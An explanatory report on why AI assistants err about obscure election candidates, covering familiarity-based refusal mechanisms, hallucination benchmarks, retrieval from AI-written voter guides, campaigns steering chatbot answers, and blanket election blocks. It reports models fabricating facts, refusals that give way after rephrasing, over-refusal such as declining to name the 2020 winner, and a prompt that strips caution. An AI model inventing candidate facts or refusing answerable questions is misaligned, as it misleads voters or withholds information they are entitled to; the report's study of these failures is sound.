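Today's assistants often decline to answer when a user asks about a person the model knows little about, so something in them must distinguish unfamiliar people from familiar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for it in three small open models, two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate signals, some with a recognizable meaning.

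The researchers first tested the models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched for signals inside the models that were active for one group and almost never for the other, and found some that fit this pattern across all four kinds of item. A familiar-name signal was active for "Michael Jordan" and an unfamiliar-name signal for "Michael Joordan". The unfamiliar-name signals were also more active for songs released after the models' training data ended.

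Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these signals affect a model's behavior by strengthening and weakening them while asking it 100 questions about unknown items. Strengthening the unfamiliar-name signal made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every question, and removing that signal made refusals much rarer. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, but it invented an answer when the familiar-name signal was strengthened. The signals were already present in the base model, which suggests that post-training connected refusal to familiarity signals that pretraining had produced.

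Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar mechanism. Signals that lead to "I can't answer" are active by default for any user question, and signals for a familiar name suppress them. The model therefore says that Michael Jordan plays basketball but declines to name a sport for Michael Batkin. Artificially activating the familiar-name signals for Batkin makes it name a seemingly random sport.

This mechanism can fail because it responds to the name, while the question is about a particular fact. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a researcher it had little information about. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Karpathy's name activated the familiar-name signals less strongly than Michael Jordan's did, but enough to suppress the refusal even though the model could not recall a paper. When researchers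 suppressed those signals, the model declined to name one.

A half-familiar name can be the riskiest kind, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose a model answers whenever it treats a name as familiar, even if it lacks the fact a voter wants. If it treats a governor's name as familiar every time and has the fact 95 percent of the time, it will be wrong 5 percent of the time. If it treats a first-time candidate's name as familiar 3 percent of the time and never has the fact, it will be wrong 3 percent of the time. For a county commissioner who has appeared in a few dozen news stories, it might treat the name as familiar 60 percent of the time but have the fact in only a fifth of those cases, so it will be wrong 48 percent of the time.

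If this is right, people who have held a minor office for years may get worse answers than newcomers. But nobody has tested it on politicians, and Ferrando and colleagues discarded the most relevant cases, the items about which a model got exactly one fact right. The effects they found were also weaker in the two larger models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the behavior required signals much stronger than natural ones, so familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. Current models are far larger, and their developers may have improved the connection between familiarity and refusal.

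Models carry some information about how much they can recall. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, trained a simple program to read a model's internal representation of a name and predict how accurately the model would answer questions about it. Ferrando and colleagues found a separate signal of uncertainty in a small Gemma model, active just before the model answered. Given one right answer and one wrong one, the signal could be used to tell which was which about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Developers could use such signals to make refusals depend on whether the model knows the fact requested, as well as whether it recognizes the name.

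Asking the model directly works less well. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma models whether they were sure they knew an item, the models leaned toward "yes" even for unknown ones. In a companion example to the dissertation test, researchers asked DeepSeek to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different dates in three tries, none in the right season.

### One name, several people

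A shared name can trigger the same mechanism for someone the model has no information about. If a first-time city council candidate has the same name as a well-known football coach, the model may treat the name as familiar and answer questions about her when it should decline.

The way models retrieve facts adds to the problem. In the Gemma models, Ferrando and colleagues found that early parts of the network combine the pieces of a name at its last word or fragment, and later parts retrieve facts from there. To tell one person from another, a model has only the name and the words around it, such as a town and an office, rather than a unique identifier like a voter registration number. This is usually enough for well-documented people. "Michael Jordan the Berkeley professor" leads to machine learning because plenty of text connects those words. For a candidate with a thin record, very little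 text connects her name to her town and office.

Suppose the training data contain 200 passages about a realtor and two about a candidate with the same name. About 99 percent of what the model learned to expect after that name concerns the realtor. When asked about the candidate, the model may describe the realtor's career, or mix the two people and fill the gaps with typical details. AlgorithmWatch's audit found answers that combined several people who shared a candidate's name, which is consistent with this explanation, but the audit did not look inside the models.

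Confusing a candidate with a namesake is in one way worse than inventing a detail, because the mistake is harder to detect. If a model attributes a namesake's fraud conviction to the candidate, a voter who checks will find a real news story with the right name in it, whereas a search for an invented conviction would find nothing and might make the voter suspicious. Comparing the age, address or middle name would expose the mistake, but a short news story may not include any of them.

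How often this happens is unknown. The common benchmarks use questions with one clear subject, so they lack most of the ambiguity of a name on a county ballot.

### What tests of memory show

The clearest early evidence that language models make more errors in biographies of lesser-known people came from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method splits a generated biography into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia, which supported only 58 percent of ChatGPT's claims. The models they tested are long out of date, and even the least-known people in the test had a Wikipedia article.

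Later tests mostly use short questions, and the useful ones count wrong answers separately from refusals. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists results for two small OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of trivia questions. Without web access, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and declined about 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and declined about half. The two models had almost the same amount of knowledge, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many false answers.

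A hallucination rate alone can mislead. PersonQA, an OpenAI test about real people, is the closest in subject to questions about candidates. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gave rates of 16 percent for o1, 33 percent for o3 and 48 percent for o4-mini, and presented them as evidence that each new model was worse. But OpenAI released o4-mini alongside o3 as a smaller, cheaper model, so it would have less knowledge of people anyway. Without the share of right answers and refusals, it is unclear whether the models had become less informed or more likely to guess.

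That willingness varies between models on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of these questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 percent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. When Haas, Yona and colleagues introduced the set in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), the best model scored 55.6 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share of its attempted answers that are correct. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*.

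In August 2026, Epoch AI started adding an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Among the models it retested, refusals fell from 15 percent of questions on average to under 1 percent. The change was sensible for Epoch, which wants to compare how much models know, but its current scores no longer measure when a model declines to answer. The drop also suggests that a voter can accidentally remove most of an assistant's caution by typing "just give me your best guess about her background," which is much the same request.

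The most informative current test is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for a refusal. Scores range from −100 to 100. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) put 6,000 questions to the leading models of the time. Only three scored above zero, and the best got 4.8. A year later, scores are far higher, even though the October 2026 version dropped questions that had become too easy. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

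Its hallucination rate measures how often a model that fails to answer a question correctly gives a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. This unusual definition suits questions about obscure candidates well. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11 percent. Together with its score, this means it gets about 59 percent of all questions right and 5 percent wrong. Fable 5.1 gets more right, 68 percent, but its score implies that it also gets about 22 percent wrong, which is roughly two in three of the questions it fails to answer correctly.

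A model will nearly always lack the right answer about a candidate nobody has written about, so this rate matters more than overall accuracy. Suppose a model is asked 40 questions about obscure candidates and can answer four from memory. At Gemini 4 Carbon's rate, it would get about four of the other 36 wrong and decline the remaining 32. At Fable 5.1's rate, it would get about 25 wrong. Even at the lower rate, about half the answers it gave would be wrong, because it knew so few of the right ones.

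The real numbers for local candidates could be better or worse, because the questions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* cover fields such as law, health, business and software, and a model may decline more readily when asked about a name that sounds like a private person's. A low hallucination rate also doesn't prove that a model is useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate on the earlier version of the test, at 1 percent. It probably declined nearly every question it could not answer, which would be most of the test.

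Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1, when answering from memory, declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers. Companies' published figures can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and a few hours later gave 2 percent. The same edit lowered the figure for Astra's predecessor from 12.2 to 9.4 percent. OpenAI said the revised numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get. Astra's rate was well below its predecessor's in both versions, but an average of 2 percent on one company's questions does not show how often the model will be wrong about a candidate for the library board.

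Almost all of these tests, like the election audits, ask about things somebody has documented, and higher scores cannot remove that limitation. A first-time candidate for a school board has no Wikipedia article in any language, but *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires Wikipedia to support every answer in its test of memory and draws its questions from topics that interest many users. Even ECLeKTic, a deliberately hard set of questions, uses Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language. *Honesty & Hallucinations* puts Mythos Preview's share of wrong answers on ECLeKTic at 12.1 percent, the lowest of the models compared.

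One way around this is to have the person in question check the answers. In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Stockholm, tested 29 models on his own life. The strongest models were good at spotting the statements he had identified as false, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Monperrus has published a great deal, so his results would be a poor guide to how models answer questions about a county assessor. But the same method would work for local candidates, including the half-familiar ones that existing benchmarks leave out.

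## Does searching the web solve the problem?

Searching the web fixes some of the errors from relying on memory, but only if somebody has published the right answer. For a little-known candidate, a search may find nothing useful, an out-of-date page, or pages written by the candidate, an opponent or another AI system.

Most of the evidence on retrieval concerns voting procedures, national parties, and races for Congress and statewide office. The case closest to local office involves a candidate for the Missouri state legislature.

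### What a search repairs

An assistant that searches the web can describe a candidate who filed her papers last month. It can also link to the pages it used, so a voter can check a claim in a minute.

De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models about voting rules in ten states, with web search available. About 63 percent of all the answers were accurate and complete, but only about a third of those that cited no sources were. The researchers left searching up to the models, so the questions answered without sources may have differed from the rest in other ways.

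A link only helps if the page supports the claim, so a voter still has to open it and check what it says about the candidate. States United cites a study commissioned by The New York Times in which Google's AI Overviews referred to sources that did not support their statements 37 to 56 percent of the time, depending on the model. The study used general questions, so its rates may not hold for questions about elections.

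### When the right page is missing or old

Search engines return the closest matches they can find, even when none of them answers the question. A search for a first-time candidate's view on a school bond may bring up the district's page about the bond, her party's platform and a realtor with the same name. An assistant can use these results to write a fluent answer with three links without having found her view.

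Sometimes the page exists but the assistant can't open it. Duncan and Schaul (2026) reported in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* that Ballotpedia was accidentally blocking ChatGPT until October, only weeks before the midterms. Ballotpedia's chief executive, Leslie Graves, blamed faulty security settings. During the block, ChatGPT could have found little about a candidate who had a full Ballotpedia profile, and a voter would have had no way to know whether little information existed or ChatGPT couldn't reach it.

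An outdated page is harder to spot, because everything on it may once have been true. Arizona used to give voters five business days after an election to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot, but in 2026 it gave them five calendar days. Five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old deadline. Because nearly all the models made the same mistake, the likely cause is that current pages were hard to find.

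The models also did worse when a rule came up within a broader question. Utah asks voters for a four-digit identification number on mail ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the number is missing. When researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 9 answers to broader questions about voting by mail that mentioned the number, only 4 also mentioned the signature check. A request for a guide to a whole ballot is very broad, so an assistant may check each candidate less carefully than if the voter had asked about only one.

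Web pages about candidates can be out of date. A losing campaign's website from 2022 may still be online with positions the candidate has dropped, and a school district may still list a trustee who left in June. Even closely watched races have this problem. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported outdated information about candidates in a study of 63 battleground races for the House, the Senate and governor. The AI answers averaged about ten citations each, so a long list of sources doesn't guarantee that any of them is current.

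### Wikipedia instead of the official list

The best source for who is running is the list kept by the office where candidates file their papers. States United found that in nearly every condition it tested, none of the assistants' answers about candidates for governor, attorney general and secretary of state linked directly to a state election site. But 82 percent of ChatGPT's answers about polling places did link to such a site, probably because ChatGPT had no other way to answer.

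ChatGPT's answers about candidates had an average of 5.6 Wikipedia links for governors' races and between 6.4 and 6.8 for the other two offices. Across the whole study, Wikipedia supplied only 429 of 3,481 links, or 12 percent, while state and local government supplied 42 percent. If ChatGPT gave about 46 answers about candidates, as the study's other percentages suggest, those answers contained about two thirds of all the Wikipedia links. The overall mix of sources therefore looks much more official than the mix a voter gets when asking about candidates.

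States United objects that anyone can edit Wikipedia and that its lists can lag behind official ones. But the researchers found no false statements in these answers, and a Wikipedia article about a governor's race usually has many editors. The bigger problem for local races is that Wikipedia rarely has an article about a contest for county clerk or library board, so an assistant has to find another source.

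### Who fills a data void

If only two pages discuss a candidate, both will rank near the top of a search, and one new page can change what an assistant tells voters.

Dustin Lloyd, a Democratic primary candidate for Missouri's state legislature, found it easier than he had expected to change what chatbots said about him, according to The Straits Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Chatbots had only basic information about him, and one recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. After Lloyd added questions and answers about himself to his campaign site, chatbots began connecting his personal history to his policies, and the one that had recommended Lakins now favored him.

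This is one before-and-after comparison, and assistants can give different answers to the same question, so the changed recommendation could be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the new details about Lloyd. Nothing in the report suggests that his page was false, but a voter who asked for a neutral comparison got one that depended on which candidate had written the more useful web page.

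Lloyd had used CampSight, a tool from the progressive group Run for Something that shows campaigns how chatbots describe them and what to publish in response. Jordan Haines, who leads the team that built it, said in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. But Haines has a tool to promote, and Beth Simone Noveck, a Northeastern University professor who studies AI and democracy, told the Times that the process is really difficult to control. They may both be right about different candidates, because a Senate candidate's page competes with thousands of others, while a school board candidate's may have no competition.

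Campaign material appears in chatbots' answers even in Senate races. Researchers who compared answers about Georgia's two candidates found that chatbots repeatedly used Jon Ossoff's issue pages because they were detailed and clearly labeled, according to NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems*. When the research company Caucus AI asked three chatbots about Mary Peltola, a Senate candidate in Alaska, all three cited her slogan, "Fish. Family. Freedom."

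Some consultants also want to place material outside the candidate's own site. Reuters obtained a pitch to Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts, that proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, material for YouTube and Reddit, and paid placements on sites that chatbots already cite (The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*). There is no evidence that the campaign accepted. Paid placements would be worse for voters than a campaign page, because a site that looks independent can hide who paid for the text. Such work can cost tens of thousands of dollars a month, but in a local race a few pages might be enough to influence a chatbot's answers.

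Edits to existing pages can also reach voters quickly. The Straits Times reports that Caucus AI found new Wikipedia text in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes. An editor may take longer than that to notice a false claim, especially on a page few people read.

Campaign pages may also reveal less about candidates than they used to. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that campaigns short of money have rapidly adopted AI tools. A candidate is still responsible for an issues page that a chatbot drafted for her. But if she barely read it, the page may list positions typical of school board candidates rather than her own, and an assistant that cites it would pass them on to voters as hers.

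Partisan sites that pose as local newspapers can also fill a data void. AARP's *8 Things to Know About Election Disinformation in the Age of AI* says these "pink slime" sites have official-sounding names and undisclosed funding from political operatives on the left and the right. A Yale University study found that people often trust them more than real local news sites. An assistant that attributes a claim to one of these sites by name can make users more likely to mistake it for a real county paper.

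No one knows how often assistants cite such sites when answering questions about local candidates, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group found in February that AI tools could read far-right sites and sites with very low factual standards more easily than center-left or highly factual outlets. But de la Fuente and colleagues found no tendency to cite partisan sources in answers about voting rules, where government sites supplied 60 percent of citations and civic nonprofits another 25 percent. Every state publishes its voting rules, so assistants had plenty of official material to cite. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to very local topics.

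### Copies and AI-written voter guides

Checking several pages protects against a bad one only if the pages are independent. Suppose each of three pages has a 10 percent chance of being wrong about a candidate's occupation. If the writers checked it separately, all three pages will be wrong 0.1 percent of the time. If two of the pages copied the first, all three will be wrong 10 percent of the time, and the voter will see three sources that agree.

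Assistants that search the web can make it harder to notice that a source is a copy. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* reports that chatbots cite republished or AI-summarized copies of news articles in preference to the originals. For a local candidate, the only original source may be one news story or a biography she wrote herself.

AI-written voter guides can repeat the same mistake across thousands of pages. Schaul and Duncan traced some of the errors in the Washington Post's test to such sites. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district and cited myvotega.com, which had the same error and labels much of its content as AI-generated. Kevin Cronin, who runs the site, called it a small beta project and himself "just a guy with a laptop." He had not expected a chatbot to use the site and has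 since corrected the page.

The Ballot Brief had far more influence. Ben Torres Ezrick, a former technology executive, built it by sending AI agents across the web to compile profiles of thousands of candidates, and he wanted chatbots to use it. Duncan and Schaul reported that in the Post's tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22 percent of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. Ezrick's own data showed more than 680,000 references from Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

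The Post found numerous errors on the site. The site credited Senator Jon Husted of Ohio with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office, and Copilot repeated the claim. It also merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. Because that error is in the source, an assistant that summarized the page perfectly would still mislead voters. When the site had failed to find the campaign websites of some members of Congress, their profiles wrongly said they appeared to have none.

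These errors concern members of Congress and candidates whose records are fairly easy to check. The Post did not report an error rate for the site's local candidates, about whom the agents would have had much less to read. Ezrick said he strives for accuracy and doesn't want the site to be a voter's only resource. He changed how it works after seeing the Post's findings.

The chatbots' reliance on the site also changed within weeks. After the Post shared its results with OpenAI, ChatGPT's citation rate fell from 22 to 4 percent. Claude mostly used established nonprofit guides in the first round of tests but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second. So a voter can't assume that an assistant that used good sources in September was still using them in October.

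Chatbots also regularly cited two similar sites, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. Jacob Loukota, who founded Smarter.Vote, thinks chatbots pick his site because it cites its sources. If so, they may be treating citations as a sign of reliability, although an AI-written page can cite many sources and still get them wrong. The problem extends beyond elections. Mowafak Allaham, a doctoral student at Northwestern University, found that AI had produced 16 percent of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment.

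### What models do with incomplete or conflicting pages

A wrong answer can come from the pages a search returns or from how the model uses them. In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) studied how models use text by supplying it themselves. They used official voting guides from the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands, which give each party's positions on policy statements and its reasons for them. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash to explain a party's position on a statement, giving them either the relevant passage or one of five altered versions.

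Each answer received a score for how accurately it represented the evidence, whether it was impartial, and whether it sounded as certain as the evidence allowed. These are the average scores for the German election:

| Text the model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| The party's own explanation | 97% |
| The explanation among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of 97% |
| The position of the party's most distant opponent, under the party's name | Within 1 point of 97% |
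| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague version of the explanation | 85% |
| The explanation and a passage that conflicted with it | 80% |

The high score for the swapped position offers limited reassurance, because the benchmark rewards a model for accurately reporting the text it receives. The models largely did so even when the text contradicted the party's real position. Following the text makes sense if the page is newer than the model's training. But if a false page can override what a model has learned about a national party, the model has even less knowledge to check a false page against when the candidate is unknown.

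When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 declined to answer every time. Claude and Qwen almost always acknowledged that the evidence was missing, but they often answered from memory anyway. These answers matched the party's actual position 93 percent of the time for Claude and 79 percent for Qwen, probably because the training data included a great deal about these parties. Answering from memory would produce far more errors about a school board candidate, because the training data contains little about them.

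Vague passages led to more invented claims. About a quarter of the answers added claims that the text did not support, and only 61 percent made the limits of the evidence clear. Local campaign pages are often vague, so this may be the most relevant result. An assistant could easily attribute a position on a property tax increase to a candidate who has only promised "strong schools and responsible budgets."

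The models had the most trouble with conflicting passages. GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted whichever position came first in the German test, but not in the Dutch test. Claude mentioned both positions without fully covering either. For two newer parties, Germany's Bündnis Sahra Wagenknecht and the Dutch BBB, the models typically merged the conflicting positions into one. Peters and colleagues suggest that a model that knows little about a party may not notice when the evidence conflicts. They inferred this from the pattern of answers, and the topics may also have affected the results. If they are right, models will be especially bad at spotting contradictions about local candidates.

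Three smaller AI models scored the answers by majority vote, without a human check, and a minor unsupported detail could count as much as an invented policy. Each test also changed only one thing. Real search results for a local candidate may be vague, outdated and contradictory at once, so scores on them could well be lower.

### What an assistant remembers about the voter

Two voters can get different sources for the same question even if the search returns identical pages, as Hagar found in the 3,000 trials with stored memories. The trials used TRACE, a system for changing one part of an AI agent at a time. For each of five questions, the search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false or conspiratorial claim.

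Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question ten times with no stored memory and ten times with each of nine short memories. Each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one, with the articles in the same order. A memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk had no detectable effect, which suggests that a memory's content matters, not just its presence.

A remembered preference for a publisher had the largest effect. When that publisher was right-leaning, it appeared among the first three citations in 78 percent of GPT-6 Astra's answers, up from 24 percent. A memory that the user was a Republican had a smaller effect, equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The shift for Democrats was too small to be statistically significant, perhaps because the citations already leaned left. The user's occupation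 made no significant difference.

The memory about distrust of mainstream media also included the detail that the user was developing a theory about the integrity of the midterms, so it is unclear which part affected the answers. With this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited the false or conspiratorial article in 54 percent of its answers, up from 24 percent without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited the article slightly less often with the memory than without it, and the three OpenAI models never cited it. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, since an answer may link to a false claim to correct it.

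Only one of the questions concerned a named candidate, Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the US Senate in Michigan. The effect could be smaller for a school board candidate with only two web pages about her, because a model has fewer sources to choose from. But it could be larger in real products, where a memory may change the search terms as well as the choice among the results. TRACE kept the search results fixed, so it could not detect any effect of changed search terms.

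### Which source can support which claim

An assistant should decide what kind of claim it is making before it chooses a source, because no single ranking of sources works for every question. An official candidate list is the best evidence that someone is running, but it is useless for finding out her views on reading lessons. A campaign page is good evidence of what a candidate says but poor evidence of what she did.

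| Claim | Best source | Next best | Not enough alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is running for this office | The election office's current candidate list | A curated source that links to the list | Wikipedia or her campaign page |
| She holds this position | Her current website, statement or forum remarks | A news interview or her questionnaire answers as a civic group published them | Her party's platform or an opponent's page |
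| She did this in office | Minutes and recorded votes | A news report that draws on them | Her campaign page |
| She has this job or qualification | A record from the employer or licensing body | A news report that confirmed it | Her ballot occupation or biography |
| These donors support her | Campaign finance reports | A news report that draws on them | An opponent's advertisement |
| She committed this offense | A court record that matches more than her name | A news report that confirmed her identity | A partisan site or social media post |

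An AI-written guide is not enough evidence for any of these claims, but it may link to a source that is. A partisan site can show that somebody has accused a candidate of something, but not that the accusation is true. Pages that repeat one another count as one source, and a page from an earlier campaign can support only claims about that campaign.

For a first-time candidate, an assistant will often find a good source for only two of these claims: that she is running and what she promises to do.

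## When should an assistant decline to answer?

An assistant should not state a specific fact about a little-known candidate unless it has found a source for it. It should still share what it can support, which usually means giving a partial answer. Developers have also tried simpler policies, either blocking election questions or answering everything with a warning.

Most of the evidence on refusals comes from national and statewide elections, but research on how voters choose when they know little includes city council and school board races.

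### Blocking election questions

A block is easy to apply evenly, because it doesn't depend on how much the model knows about each candidate. It also keeps the worst answers from voters. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* describes one such answer from the 2024 British general election. When researchers asked Perplexity who was standing in the Welsh constituency of Blaenau Gwent and Rhymney, it got one name right and apparently invented most of the others. A link to the official list would have served a voter better. Page Gardner, whose nonprofit commissioned the October study of voting questions, thinks AI systems that can't get simple facts straight "should not be in the business of providing them."

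Google took a similar view at first. In December 2023, it announced in *How we're approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* that it would restrict election answers "out of an abundance of caution." TechCrunch reported that as the restrictions spread around the world in early 2024, questions about parties, candidates or politicians began to return a preset message. Google later extended the restrictions to other products, including AI Overviews in its search results.

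With its block on election questions in place, Gemini answered only 10 of the Reuters Institute's 100 questions, and two of those answers were wrong. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, found that Gemini answered 2 percent of prompts about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. They concluded that strict, consistent blocking was safer than blocking almost nothing, as ChatGPT did.

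Microsoft's Copilot was much less consistent. In August 2024 it blocked about 35 percent of AlgorithmWatch's questions about German state elections. The figure rose to about 80 percent after AlgorithmWatch reported its findings to Microsoft, but on some topics concerning parties or candidates it was only 2 percent. Stanusch and colleagues found that Copilot blocked 93 percent of questions about the European election in English but only 23 percent in Greek. When they repeated part of the test three months later, the rate in English had fallen from 90 to 30 percent.

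These differences probably come from how such blocks work. A separate layer of software checks the conversation and replaces the model's answer with a fixed message if it detects an election topic. Detection seems to depend partly on particular words, since replacing US election terms with European ones lowered Copilot's blocking rate from 91 to about 72 percent. A filter can easily recognize a president's name or the phrase "polling place," but is much less likely to recognize the name of someone who filed for the library board last week. Blocks may therefore fail most often for the candidates a model knows least about.

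Google has since dropped most of its restrictions in the United States. In June, Bernard (2026) found in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that Gemini and AI Mode answered election questions, although Google's default search still left out AI content. In September, Richardson (2026) announced in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* that Google was adding official data on polling places and registration deadlines to its AI products.

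The situation in Brazil is less clear. Jornal Já's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that month that Gemini still refused to answer even basic questions, such as who a candidate is, and sent users to the national electoral court. The newspaper cited Google as its source but named no spokesperson or document, so the report is weak evidence.

Microsoft published no election policy for the 2026 midterms. Copilot was answering questions by October, when Gardner reported that it gave wrong or outdated answers to one in four voting questions.

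Even without a general block on election questions, an assistant can decline too often. Bickerton (2026) reported in *Google responds to its AI refusing to say who won 2020 election* that in late October, Google's AI Mode told American users that Donald Trump had won the 2016 presidential election but sent them to official results when they asked who won in 2020. Katz (2026) found the same day, in *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, that the Gemini app named Joe Biden as the winner.

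Google blamed a technical gap for AI Mode's failure to say who won the 2020 election. It said AI Mode checks its answers about elections against news coverage or Associated Press results for recent races, and against historical records for older ones. Molloy (2026), in *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, guesses that the checking step failed and AI Mode declined because it could not confirm the answer. If so, the rule was reasonable but relied too heavily on a few sources. Most school board races get little or no news coverage, so a similar rule would block nearly every question about them, including those that a county website could answer. AI Mode also gave no reason for declining, and some users assumed a political motive.

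### What voters do without an answer

A voter who gets no answer still has a ballot to fill in, and research on local elections suggests that the order of the names may then influence the choice. *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects* (Meredith and Salant, 2013) examines city council and school board elections in California, which orders names by a randomly drawn alphabet. Candidates listed first won 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect.

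A familiar name also helps a candidate. For *Name Recognition and Candidate Support* (2013), Kam and Zechmeister put up yard signs for an invented candidate near a school in Nashville before a metropolitan council election. Parents who drove past the signs were about ten percentage points more likely than other parents to put him among their top three choices, although they knew only his name.

A party label is a better guide than either, but most school board ballots don't include one. In *Teams Without Uniforms*, Schaffner, Streb and Wright (2001) found that voters relied less on party and more on incumbency when ballots had no party labels.

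An assistant can therefore help a voter even if it is less reliable than researching the candidates at the clerk's office, as long as it is better than picking the first name on the list. But an invented scandal is worse than random ballot order in one way, because it hurts the same candidate every time it appears, while nobody knows in advance whom a random order will favor.

Blocks also often fail when a voter rephrases the question. NPR tested five chatbots on New York races from governor down to state assembly, posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. Bot Mutiny reports that all five declined to recommend candidates at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. The researchers NPR consulted call these "leaky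 refusals."

OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. But Chris Johnson, a libertarian-leaning Republican in Atlanta, did the same thing without trying to test anything. He asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's May primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to use the candidates' voting history, and then it suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. "It felt easier, but I am not sure that everything was correct," he said in the report that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted.

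Refusing at first and then answering when pressed can be worse than always answering or always refusing, because only voters who persist get the list. The voters who don't get it may also differ from the rest, for example in the language they use. In Gardner's study, 32 percent of answers to voting questions in Spanish were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

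NPR's chatbots declined to recommend a candidate, which is different from declining to describe one. An assistant may avoid endorsements to remain neutral, even if it knows everything about a race. It can still report who is running and what each candidate has published.

### Answering everything with a caveat

The opposite policy is to answer whatever the voter asks and add a warning that AI can make mistakes. Its supporters can point out that voters are used to weighing doubtful claims from campaigns, neighbors and newspapers. An imperfect answer with links also gives them something to check. Velez, the Columbia political scientist, told the Times that a year earlier he would have advised voters to use an ordinary web search instead, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

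Refusals can also introduce bias. In the Reuters Institute's test, ChatGPT declined to say whether the Conservatives were expected to do better than at the previous election, but answered a similar question about Labour. Bernard notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both count refusals to discuss certain political topics against a model when they measure political bias. He doubts that refusing is itself a sign of bias, and he has a point if a model refuses evenly across parties. But a developer might still count refusals because they can be uneven, as ChatGPT's were.

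This policy is weak because it puts the same warning on every answer. Suppose 95 percent of an assistant's claims about a governor are right, but only 40 percent of its claims about a library board candidate are. With the same warning on both answers, a voter who ignores it will believe a mostly false biography of the candidate, while one who takes it seriously will distrust a good account of the governor. AlgorithmWatch reached a similar conclusion in 2024, calling generic advice to "check information" unhelpful because many people turn to chatbots for easy answers. It wanted models to indicate how current their information was and to stop extrapolating about lesser-known candidates.

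A warning to check the answer matters most for little-known candidates, but claims about them are the hardest to check. A voter can compare a claim about the governor with a dozen news stories, but may find nothing to confirm or refute a claim about a library board candidate.

### Deciding claim by claim

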